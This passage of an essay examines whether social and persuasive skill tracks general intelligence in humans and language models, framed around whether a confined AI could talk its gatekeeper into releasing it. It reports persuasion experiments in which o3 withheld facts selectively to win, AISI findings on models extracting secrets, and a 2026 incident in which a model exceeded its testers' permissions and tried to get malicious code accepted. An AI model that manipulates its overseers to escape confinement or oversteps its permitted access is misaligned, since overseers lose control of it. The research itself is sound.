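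The Swedish scores count against the idea that general ability is nearly all a leader needs. But they are roughly what we would expect if companies chose leaders for outstanding social skill and general ability contributed modestly to that skill, and they would fit equally well if companies chose people for their connections. The forum post *intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests another reason the cleverest people seldom lead: voters often don't want a schemer, because they can more easily check that someone with plain principles will serve their interests. A gatekeeper has even more reason than a voter to be wary of a clever schemer, so an AI's obvious intelligence might make it less persuasive.

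Whatever the true value of r, it describes humans, who all share one brain design. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* explains why we share it. Complex biological machinery depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If a population had two different complex designs, children would usually inherit a scrambled mixture of both. People can therefore differ in many small ways but not in their basic machinery, so even Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as everyone else.

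A correlation between two abilities in humans measures how they vary together across small differences in a single design. Among old cars of the same model, those with good acceleration may also have good brakes, because some owners maintain their cars better than others. That correlation would not show whether a new kind of vehicle has good brakes, since its maker might have fitted a racing engine and left out the brakes.

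A low correlation (r) between social skill and general intelligence in humans would be little comfort to someone guarding an AI. Almost everyone has the basic abilities needed to deal with other people, and r concerns only the differences that remain. A high r also would not show that an AI good at science must be good with people. Psychologists use the letter g for the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. As *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* puts it, g reflects the fact that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are "generally intelligent across all domains". Bensinger, who took the risk from AI seriously, could think of no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as g for AIs.

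He quoted Bostrom's example of a future AI that people somehow establish has an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom thought they would still have no idea what it could do, since it might consist of special-purpose algorithms for intelligence tests and not much else. IQ scales usually have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so this AI would be about 424 SD above the human mean. With r = 0.3, the model's estimate of its social skill would be 127 SD above the mean, which is meaningless.

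*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that no single scale can capture general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. On this account, an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability, and failure at an apparently obvious task does not rule out outstanding general intelligence. A gatekeeper who sees an AI make a clumsy joke should therefore not conclude that it is harmless.

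Comparisons among language models avoid part of this problem. Many have similar designs and are trained on overlapping text, so a correlation between reasoning and social skill across existing models is some evidence about the next one built in the same way. The correlation would be weak evidence about a model trained almost entirely on chemistry, whose social skill would have to transfer from its other abilities.

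## Are social ability and general intelligence separate in humans?

Psychologists have tried for more than a century to measure people's social skill separately from their general intelligence. Most of the average correlations they have found between the two are about 0.2 to 0.4, so the r of 0.3 in the worked example above is realistic. But their tests mainly measure how well someone understands other people, which is only part of persuasion.

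### Thorndike's proposal

The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920), in *Intelligence and Its Uses*, distinguished abstract intelligence (dealing with ideas and symbols), mechanical intelligence (dealing with objects) and social intelligence (the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls"). He expected people to be fairly consistent within each kind and much less consistent across them. The best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman, whereas a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman or a confidence man. He still thought the kinds were related, since someone notably intelligent in one respect is usually above average in others.

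Social intelligence was harder to test than abstract intelligence, which the US army had already tested in nearly two million recruits. Thorndike considered showing children photographs of women and asking which one was worried, or which one was saying "I will not", but he doubted that pictures could safely replace real people. He thought social intelligence needs people to respond to, time to adapt, and a face, a voice and gestures to work with. A persuader at a text terminal would have only the first two.

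Psychologists wrote paper tests of social intelligence anyway, but struggled to show that they measured anything new. In one study of 646 people, scores on the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated at 0.78 with reading comprehension, after a correction for measurement error, so the test may have mostly measured reading. By the 1960s the psychologist Lee Cronbach had concluded from the many attempts that "this line of approach is fruitless", and research slowed for decades. According to the handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2019), most of the research has treated social intelligence as an ability comparable to IQ. That approach suits the "understand" part of Thorndike's definition better than the "manage" part.

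### Tests about people and tests about things

Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants. They classed tests of social intelligence, emotional intelligence and personal intelligence (skill at understanding personality) as people-centred, and tests involving numbers, shapes and abstract patterns as thing-centred. Vocabulary and reading fall in between, because words concern both people and things.

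People-centred tests correlate less strongly with thing-centred tests than thing-centred tests do with one another, which suggests that people-centred tests don't measure only general intelligence. On average, two thing-centred tests correlate at 0.74, two people-centred tests at 0.43, and a people-centred test and a thing-centred one at 0.29. The table gives some of the more specific averages, all corrected for measurement error.

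| Correlation with | Social intelligence | Emotional intelligence | Personal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.30 | 0.29 | no data |
| Spatial ability | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Ability with numbers | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Other social intelligence tests | 0.33 | 0.23 | no data |
| Other emotional intelligence tests | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

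Bryan and Mayer conclude that people-centred abilities are partly distinct. They cite findings that, after allowing for verbal, numerical and spatial ability, personal intelligence still predicts grades in college courses about people, but not in science and engineering courses. This supports their conclusion, though they warn that a second test can improve a prediction just by adding reliable information that the first one missed.

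Two tests of social intelligence correlate with each other at only 0.33, hardly more than either does with abstract reasoning. This is a different problem from the one Cronbach worried about, which was that social intelligence would turn out to be general intelligence under another name.

Schlegel, Boone and Hall (2017), in *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy*, found similarly little agreement among 135 tests of how accurately people judge others' emotions, intentions, traits and truthfulness. Pairs of these tests correlated at 0.19 on average, across 103 samples with 13,683 participants. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, had found the same average correlation between general intelligence and accuracy at reading other people, across 38 samples with 2,988 participants. So a person's score on one test of judging people predicts their score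 on another about as well as their intelligence test score does.

Tests with similar content and methods agreed better, which suggests that people have several social abilities. Someone who is good at detecting lies may be mediocre at recognising fear. If so, "social intelligence" may be too broad a term for Premise 4, and it would be better to ask which social abilities a persuader needs.

### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

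A test is unreliable to the extent that chance affects its scores. A tired or lucky test-taker gets a score that does not reflect their ability, and since that luck has nothing to do with how they perform on another test, it weakens the correlation between the two. The standard formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability runs from 0, when scores are all chance, to 1, when chance plays no part. The social intelligence tests in Bryan and Mayer's analysis had an average reliability of 0.63. If researchers paired such a test with an intelligence test whose reliability is 0.90, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.30. The least reliable social test had a reliability of only 0.10, so even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.30 if that test were used instead.

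Researchers can correct a correlation for measurement error if they know how reliable their tests are. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis covering 8,611 people, gives a correlation between vocabulary and a well-known test of theory of mind of 0.25 before correction and 0.32 after.

The correction removes only chance error. It doesn't make a reading test measure social skill or make up for an unrepresentative sample. Of the 87 studies, 58 used university students, whose intelligence varies less than the population's because universities select for it. If the true correlation in the population were 0.40 and the students' intelligence scores had two-thirds of the usual spread, the correlation among students would be about 0.28.

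For both reasons, the real link between general intelligence and understanding people could be stronger than the raw figures suggest.

### Emotional intelligence

The best-developed tests of social ability measure emotional intelligence. A test-taker might name the emotion in a photographed face, say how a person would feel after a particular event, or choose the best way to calm an angry friend. These tests have right and wrong answers, unlike questionnaires where people rate their own sensitivity.

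In a 2014 study, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave 688 college students a test of emotional intelligence, along with tests of vocabulary, reasoning, number and spatial ability. The scores fitted a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top and several broad abilities below it, including emotional intelligence, spatial ability and numerical ability. On this account, emotional intelligence is related to general intelligence but distinct from it.

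*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, a paper by the designers of that widely used test, gives about 0.60 as the expected correlation between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities, roughly twice what Bryan and Mayer found for individual tests. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. The higher figure describes what several tests of an ability have in common, while a single test also measures skill at its own task, such as recognising emotions in still photographs. Correcting for chance error does not remove the effect of that skill.

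The difference matters a lot at the extremes. If r were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the exceptionally able person in the earlier example would have an expected social skill 2.4 SD above average instead of 1.2. Only about one person in 120 is more than 2.4 SD above average.

Another dispute is whether the tests can have objectively correct answers, which *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* lists among the main criticisms of the field. If the correct answer is whatever most people or a panel of experts would choose, an unusually perceptive person may lose marks for noticing something they missed. Such a test could help identify people who are bad at understanding emotions, but would be less useful for finding a person, or an AI, who is better at it than the experts.

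### Reading minds from eyes

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, is a popular measure of theory of mind in adults. Test-takers see photographs of only the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The test's designers found no significant correlation between scores and IQ, and suggested that the skill was independent of general intelligence.

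Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes and IQ*, tested that suggestion by combining 77 correlations between Eyes Test scores and intelligence, from 3,583 people. The average correlation was 0.24, about the same for verbal and non-verbal intelligence. Individual results ranged from −0.34, in a sample of six men, to 0.80, in a sample of twenty relatives of people with schizophrenia, but samples this small give unreliable estimates. Baker and colleagues did not correct for the tests' unreliability and called their estimate conservative. With reliabilities of 0.73 for the Eyes Test, the figure in *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, and an assumed 0.90 for the intelligence tests, the corrected correlation would be about 0.30.

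Some of that correlation may come from test-takers' vocabulary. *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012) found that verbal IQ helped predict the scores of 42 college students, but performance on a face-processing task did not. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) produced a shorter version and found that it was strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately related to recognising emotions. A test-taker who doesn't know what "despondent" means can't choose it, however well they read the face. The same problem troubled psychologists in Cronbach's day.

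Not every study finds a link. *Can only intelligent children do mind reading* (Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues, 2008) tested 105 children aged 8 to 11 and found no significant relation between theory of mind and general intelligence after controlling for other factors. But if the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size would fail to detect it about half the time.

A study of twins bears on whether general ability causes social skill or merely accompanies it. The editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* summarises the study, in which Isaksson and colleagues gave IQ tests and the Eyes Test to 311 pairs of twins. People with lower IQs tended to do worse on the Eyes Test, but the link was weaker when each twin was compared with the other. We would expect this if twins' shared genes and upbringing affect both abilities. The result doesn't rule out a causal effect,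 because the link did not vanish and differences between twins are small and hard to measure accurately.

### Does intelligence bring influence?

People who understand others well don't necessarily influence them, so it also helps to look at people who have gained influence. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies, using the same kind of Swedish army records that Barak and Edelman cited.

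The army tested each man's cognitive ability at 18. A psychologist also interviewed him and scored him higher if he was outgoing, persistent, independent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had scored above 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and above 92 per cent in the interview. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

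Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive, and gave the interview score a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. They estimated that a centimetre of height contributed as much as about 0.9 IQ points. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred men in management who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive but did not reach that position during the seven years of the study.

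These results are only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the interview did not test social skill. Height cannot help a persuader who communicates only in text, but writing talent might help them more than it would help an executive.

Studies of leadership in general also find a modest link. Timothy Judge and colleagues pooled the research in 2004 and found that leaders' intelligence test scores correlated at 0.17 with how others saw them, such as how effective they seemed.

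Negotiation is closer to what a confined AI would have to do. Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman reported in 1998 that intelligence made no difference when two people haggled over a single price, since one side's gain was the other's loss. Intelligence helped considerably when the negotiators could find a deal that left both better off. Asking for release while offering nothing in return resembles haggling, and a gatekeeper can win by refusing. Intelligence would matter more if the AI could offer something in return, such as a cure or a scientific discovery.

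Intelligent people do not seem to be especially manipulative. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples in 2013 and found little or no correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to use others), narcissism or psychopathy. But personality questionnaires measure how willing someone is to manipulate people, and a willing person may still be bad at it. The result is therefore better evidence about whether intelligent people want to manipulate others than about how well they could do it.

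### When one ability fails and the other does not

Correlations describe groups, but individual cases can show whether one ability can fail without the other. Neuropsychologists look for double dissociations, which require one person who reasons well but has trouble understanding people, and another with the opposite pattern. The first person alone would prove little, because the social test might be harder than the reasoning test. Finding the second rules out that explanation and shows that each ability depends on something the other doesn't need.

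Two abilities can show a double dissociation and still share some parts. In a house, the oven and the lights can each fail while the other still works, but both need electricity. A double dissociation also does not show that someone could acquire either ability without the shared parts.

Autism offers some evidence that people can reason well and still have difficulty with other people. *Reading the mind in the eyes and cognitive ability* compares 1,227 people, including 159 with autism and 563 with schizophrenia. The autistic participants scored 0.37 SD below the control group on the Eyes Test, and the gap grew to 0.44 SD when the researchers adjusted for IQ, so a lower IQ does not explain it. For people with schizophrenia, adjusting for IQ reduced the gap from 0.73 to 0.60 SD, which suggests that part of their difficulty was more general.

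The difference between the autistic and control groups is real but modest. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.44 SD means about a third of autistic people would do better on the Eyes Test than the average non-autistic person with the same IQ. The test also covers only the narrow skill of choosing a word for a photograph, which is very different from holding a conversation.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. When researchers later gave him imaginary social problems, he could suggest sensible solutions. He apparently still understood people but could no longer use that understanding to run his own life. His case is therefore stronger evidence that intelligence is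 separate from good social judgement in practice than that it is separate from theory of mind.

Writers often propose Williams syndrome as the opposite case. People with this rare genetic condition usually have an intellectual disability, but many are talkative, affectionate and strongly drawn to strangers. Their friendliness is easy to mistake for social skill, but they generally do no better on tests of theory of mind than other people with similar intellectual disabilities, and many find it hard to keep friends.

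One study in Baker and colleagues' list found a correlation of 0.12 between IQ and Eyes Test scores in 43 people with Williams syndrome, compared with 0.55 in 46 people without a disability. The two abilities might be less closely linked in Williams syndrome, but with 43 people the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

The human evidence for a double dissociation is stronger in one direction than the other. Some people with high general intelligence have serious social difficulties, but it is hard to find anyone with very low general intelligence who is excellent at understanding people. The first group matters more for Premise 4 because it shows that a mind can be good at abstract reasoning without being good with people.

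Brain injuries can also create correlations between abilities. Another study listed by Baker and colleagues found that verbal IQ and Eyes Test scores correlated at 0.13 in 91 healthy people but at 0.47 in 31 people with frontal injuries. The samples are small, so chance may explain some of the difference. But severe injuries tend to damage several abilities while mild ones tend to spare them all, which alone would make the scores correlate even if the abilities used different parts of the brain.

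### Separate networks in the brain

Brain scans show different patterns for social thinking and general reasoning. When people consider what someone else believes, activity usually rises in the middle of the frontal lobes and, on each side of the head, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Hard reasoning problems of many kinds activate other regions, towards the outer sides of the frontal and parietal lobes.

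That fits the idea that the brain has some systems specifically for understanding minds. But the two networks can work together. Baker and colleagues point out that a specialised social process might draw on general abilities such as reasoning. A persuader planning what to say over several hours would presumably need both social and general abilities.

Brain regions can also become specialised through learning, so having separate regions does not prove that they evolved for separate jobs. Literate people have a small region that responds strongly to written words, but writing is only about five thousand years old, so that region must have become specialised through learning. The regions for thinking about other minds may have developed the same way, at least in part, since children get a great deal of practice with other people. If learning can produce this kind of specialisation, a machine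 might acquire social skill without anyone designing a social module for it.

### Apes, toddlers and the social brain

Some biologists think general intelligence grew out of social life. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another, because a companion who can cooperate, compete and deceive is harder to predict than a food source. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. The idea that social demands drove the growth of primate brains became known as the social brain hypothesis. If it is right, social skill and general intelligence evolved together in humans, but an AI would not have that history.

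Later work has weakened the hypothesis. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other measures of social life. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find or provides more energy for a large brain. Group size is also a crude measure of social complexity, because living in a herd of thousands may take less social skill than living in a troop of thirty whose members form alliances and hold grudges.

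In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared physical and social abilities directly by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone, following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

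The children and the chimpanzees each succeeded about 68 per cent of the time on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for the apes. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have had a similar lead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which appear early and allow children to learn from the people around them.

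Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because the experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret another species. That could explain some of the gap in the social tasks, but not why the children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical ones, even though adult humans understand the physical world far better than chimpanzees do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that children become good with people first and then use that skill to learn about everything else.

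## Do more capable language models also understand and outplay people better?

Young children may learn about the world largely through other people, whereas a language model learns about people and the world together, by predicting text on every subject. If social skill comes with general capability, the models that are best at mathematics, coding and science should also be best at understanding people and at games that involve negotiation and bluffing.

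More capable language models usually do better on written tests of understanding people, but the pattern is less consistent in conversations and games. In one series of experiments, a model could not find out what information and preferences a simple program had been given, yet it persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did.

### One factor behind most test scores

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and researchers can use factor analysis to work out how few underlying quantities could account for this. For example, if the models that score well in law also score well in algebra and programming, a researcher could give each model a single number, its value on a common factor, and use it to predict all three scores.

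A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in the test's scores that the factor accounts for. If algebra has a loading of 0.9 and law 0.8, the factor accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in algebra scores and 64 per cent in law scores. If the two tests have nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Psychologists used the same kind of reasoning to arrive at the human g.

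Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to 591 models and 12 tests and found a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests' average loading was 0.81, so the factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks.

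The highest figure, 90 per cent, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used a closely related method, principal component analysis, on 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, the leading component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

Some analyses find more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). Scores on different tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found one main dimension and a smaller one it nicknamed "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Models high in Claudiness were relatively good at tasks that require a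 long series of actions and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

These results provide little evidence about Premise 4 because the tests did not measure social skill. Ilić and Gignac's tests covered reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Krakauer's five covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. A dominant factor across such tests shows that a model good at algebra is probably good at law, but not whether it can tell when someone is wavering.

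More capable language models may also understand emotions better. In EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding that Samuel Paech released in 2023, a model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character would feel each of several emotions. Paech found that models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. In humans, Bryan and Mayer found that tests of emotional intelligence correlate at only 0.35 with vocabulary and general knowledge.

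Part of this difference probably comes from the format, since EQ-Bench, like the George Washington test of social intelligence, may partly measure reading. Another part comes from the range of models. Among children aged 4 to 14, height would correlate strongly with vocabulary because both grow with age, although the taller children in any one school year know few extra words. Similarly, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which inflates every correlation. Models also share much of their training text, and companies work to raise their scores on widely watched benchmarks.

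Comparing only models from the same period can reduce the effect of growth. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks and found that the leading component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, arrived in the later period. Krakauer suggests that models may be starting to specialise, some in deep reasoning and others in broad recall.

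If so, social skill could also start to become less correlated with other abilities, since it is harder to practise than mathematics or coding. But Krakauer warns that the four models in his last period are too few to confirm the change. With four models and four tests, the leading component would explain around 60 per cent of the variance on average even if the scores were unrelated.

So written tests of social understanding plausibly load heavily on the general factor, but the 0.97 figure does not measure how closely persuasion follows scientific ability. To measure that, researchers have to test how models use their understanding.

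### False beliefs and transparent bags

Psychologists have long tested children's theory of mind with a story about a girl called Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Someone then moves the marble to a box, and the psychologist asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" seems to understand that Sally has a false belief.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 new problems of this kind. Each came in eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the problem. Small and old models solved none. Two of OpenAI's models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do. Nobody had trained the models specifically for the task, so theory of mind appeared to be developing along with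 their other abilities.

The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the problems could reverse the result. In one standard problem, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and someone who has not looked inside should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that they would expect chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

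Ullman argued that odd failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a mind that really tracks beliefs would not fail this way. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a model has human-like theory of mind, but it is too strict for deciding whether a model is a dangerous persuader, since one that misreads one person in five can still be persuasive with the other four.

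These particular models are now obsolete, but the dispute continues. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, cite work as recent as 2026 that found inconsistent answers to slightly altered problems. Their deeper objection to the Sally story is that someone could pass by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about beliefs. The model also only observes in this test, whereas a persuader has to find out what a particular person believes and wants, and then change it.

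### The MindGames experiments

Moore and colleagues call this more active ability planning theory of mind, and built a game called MindGames to measure it. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, each of which affects three things. In the scenario about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows five. The two players usually have different preferences.

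The persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. The designers arranged every game so that a target who learned everything would choose B. To get A, the persuader must disclose two particular facts and withhold two others. In one example, the target likes safety and fast development. It switches to A once it learns that A speeds up development and C reduces safety, but if it also learns what B offers, it chooses B.

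The game has two conditions. In REVEALED, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so in principle one well-chosen message is enough. In HIDDEN, the persuader has to find this out by asking.

In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers no information. It accepts every fact it is given and picks whichever proposal best fits its values, regardless of eloquence or flattery.

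Guessing rarely works against the bot. Of the nine facts, two must be disclosed, two must be withheld and five make no difference because the target already knows them. Only ten of the 126 possible sets of five facts include both of the facts that must be disclosed and neither of those that must be withheld. A persuader who disclosed five facts at random would therefore win about 8 per cent of the time, and no other number of facts would give better odds. Moore and colleagues, who allowed for repeated facts, estimated 7.5 per cent and rounded it up to 10 per cent as the chance level for this experiment.

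The study compared 124 people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In HIDDEN, the human persuaders won 29 per cent of their games and o3 won 6 per cent, which is no better than chance. In REVEALED, the human persuaders won 22 per cent and o3 won 65 per cent.

The messages help explain the difference. In HIDDEN, human persuaders asked the bot an average of 6.1 questions about what it knew or valued, and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, about as many as the random persuader in the calculation above would disclose. o3 also behaved much the same whether or not it could see the target's mind, while the human persuaders asked many more questions when they couldn't see it.

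In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. Each target received a list of likes and dislikes to follow, and earned a dollar for making the best choice according to that list. In the third, targets followed their own preferences, which they had described in a survey beforehand. The table shows the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
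|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | HIDDEN | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | REVEALED | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | HIDDEN | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | REVEALED | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | HIDDEN | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | REVEALED | 94% | 54% |

Against human targets, o3 had the higher success rate in every comparison, but its lead is statistically clear only in REVEALED. In the HIDDEN games with assigned values, o3 was 17 percentage points ahead, with a rough 95 per cent interval for the true difference of 3 points behind to 37 points ahead. The 94 per cent in the last row represents 17 wins in 18 games.

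Moore and colleagues also had to drop 182 games from the second experiment, leaving 184, because the target's first choice did not fit the values the target was supposed to have. They dropped 224 from the third for a similar reason, leaving 146. The remaining targets had at least understood their own position, so the results don't simply reflect inattention.

### How o3 persuaded people without finding out what they wanted

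o3 did not start asking better questions when it met human targets. In the HIDDEN games with assigned values, it asked about the target's knowledge or values less than once every two games, and disclosed 4.4 facts per game. When Moore and colleagues worked out how the rational bot would have responded to the same conversations, they found that o3 would have won only 2 per cent of them. The human persuaders would have done no better.

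Part of the explanation is that people are more helpful than the bot. A human target might ask which plan would most benefit the environment, revealing both what they care about and what they do not know. Once o3 has that information, its situation is closer to the REVEALED condition, where it excels.

People are also more accommodating than the bot. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while a person might go along with the persuader because they lost nothing by doing so. Moore and colleagues checked whether human targets made mistakes that the bot would have avoided, and found essentially none. In 19 per cent of the games with assigned values, the person's choice served those values better than the bot's would have, and it never served them worse. So o3's success in the second experiment is not evidence that it could talk people into acting against their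 interests.

The third experiment left more room for that, because people could change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. An argument like this is meant to make the target care less about something that counts against the persuader's choice, rather than to fill a gap in the target's knowledge of the proposals.

Moore and colleagues conclude that planning theory of mind and persuasive ability do not always go together. They suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between kinds of message and kinds of response. o3's behaviour fits this account, but they acknowledge that it would also fit a model that plans poorly over several messages or copes badly with an unnaturally tight-lipped partner. A language model classified each message for the bot,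 and its mistakes could also have affected the scores.

In the first experiment, people did better than o3 when the task required discovering the target's state of mind, but o3 did better when the task only required working out which facts would change the target's choice. This double dissociation suggests that finding out what someone thinks and calculating how to change it are separate skills.

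This complicates Premise 4. People who argue against boxing usually imagine an AI that models its gatekeeper in great depth, but o3 persuaded people without doing so. A model that scores poorly on theory of mind may therefore still be persuasive. However, o3 depended on its targets being forthcoming. A gatekeeper who says little about their own doubts and doesn't try to be agreeable would be more like the bot. Moore and colleagues expect people to be better than o3 at persuading listeners who think hard about each argument, but they have not tested this.

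MindGames tested only one model, o3, so it cannot show by itself whether social skill is separable from general capability. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested OpenAI's o1-preview against the same bot. o1-preview won 78 per cent of its REVEALED games and was not reliably above chance in HIDDEN. o3 is the more capable model, but it scored 65 per cent in REVEALED and also failed in HIDDEN.

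That is some evidence that planning theory of mind did not improve along with reasoning between late 2024 and early 2025, but it is weak because the two studies prompted their models differently. It is also old, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models, which may ask better questions. To find out whether the two abilities improve together, researchers would need to run the same experiment on many models, from weak to strong.

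### Getting secrets out of people

Other experiments suggest that models can be good at getting information from people who have reason to withhold it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran deception games with 16,000 people. Gausen (2025) explained in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that participants had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. She described the AI systems as "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

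The targets here were more like gatekeepers than the helpful targets in MindGames, because they stood to lose something by talking. But they were guarding against an AI that might be posing as a person, so a player who took the AI for a human had no reason to keep quiet. The result therefore reflects both skill at drawing people out and skill at passing for human, and the second wouldn't help a confined AI whose gatekeeper knows it is an AI.

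AISI has also used a guessing game to compare 35 models released from 2024 to 2026, across 5,060 conversations. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years of its research, lists both inference and persuasion among the abilities its experiments have demonstrated in AI models. Comparing 35 models is a much better way to test whether social skill rises with general capability than testing o3 alone. But if AISI divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 145, and a gap of less than about 12 percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance. A trend across all 35 would therefore be stronger evidence than the ranking of any pair.

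The same AISI publication reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This suggests that an AI built for technical work might also use social tactics, but one incident cannot show how skilled such a model is at persuasion or how often it would try it.

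### Passing for human

The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as able to think if it could pass for a person in a written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this test in 2025. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

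Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose the same model 36 per cent of the time when it had only minimal instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

The two versions of GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but a page or so of instructions raised the model's success rate by 37 percentage points. So the social skill a model displays depends a great deal on how it is asked to behave, and a poor result may reflect a poor prompt. o3 might also have scored differently in MindGames if its prompt had told it to question the bot patiently before disclosing anything.

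This dependence also weakens correlations between social skill and general capability. Companies train their assistants to be polite, thorough and open about being AI, and these traits give a model away in a Turing test. A more capable model with more of this training could therefore do worse than a less capable one. It would fail because of its manner, which a user can often change with a paragraph of text.

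The Turing test measures imitation, which is only one social skill. A machine can pass it without getting the judge to do anything for it. Jones and Bergen's result is most relevant to an AI that tries to reach people who do not know it is an AI, such as the open-source maintainer in AISI's account.

### Games of bluff and betrayal

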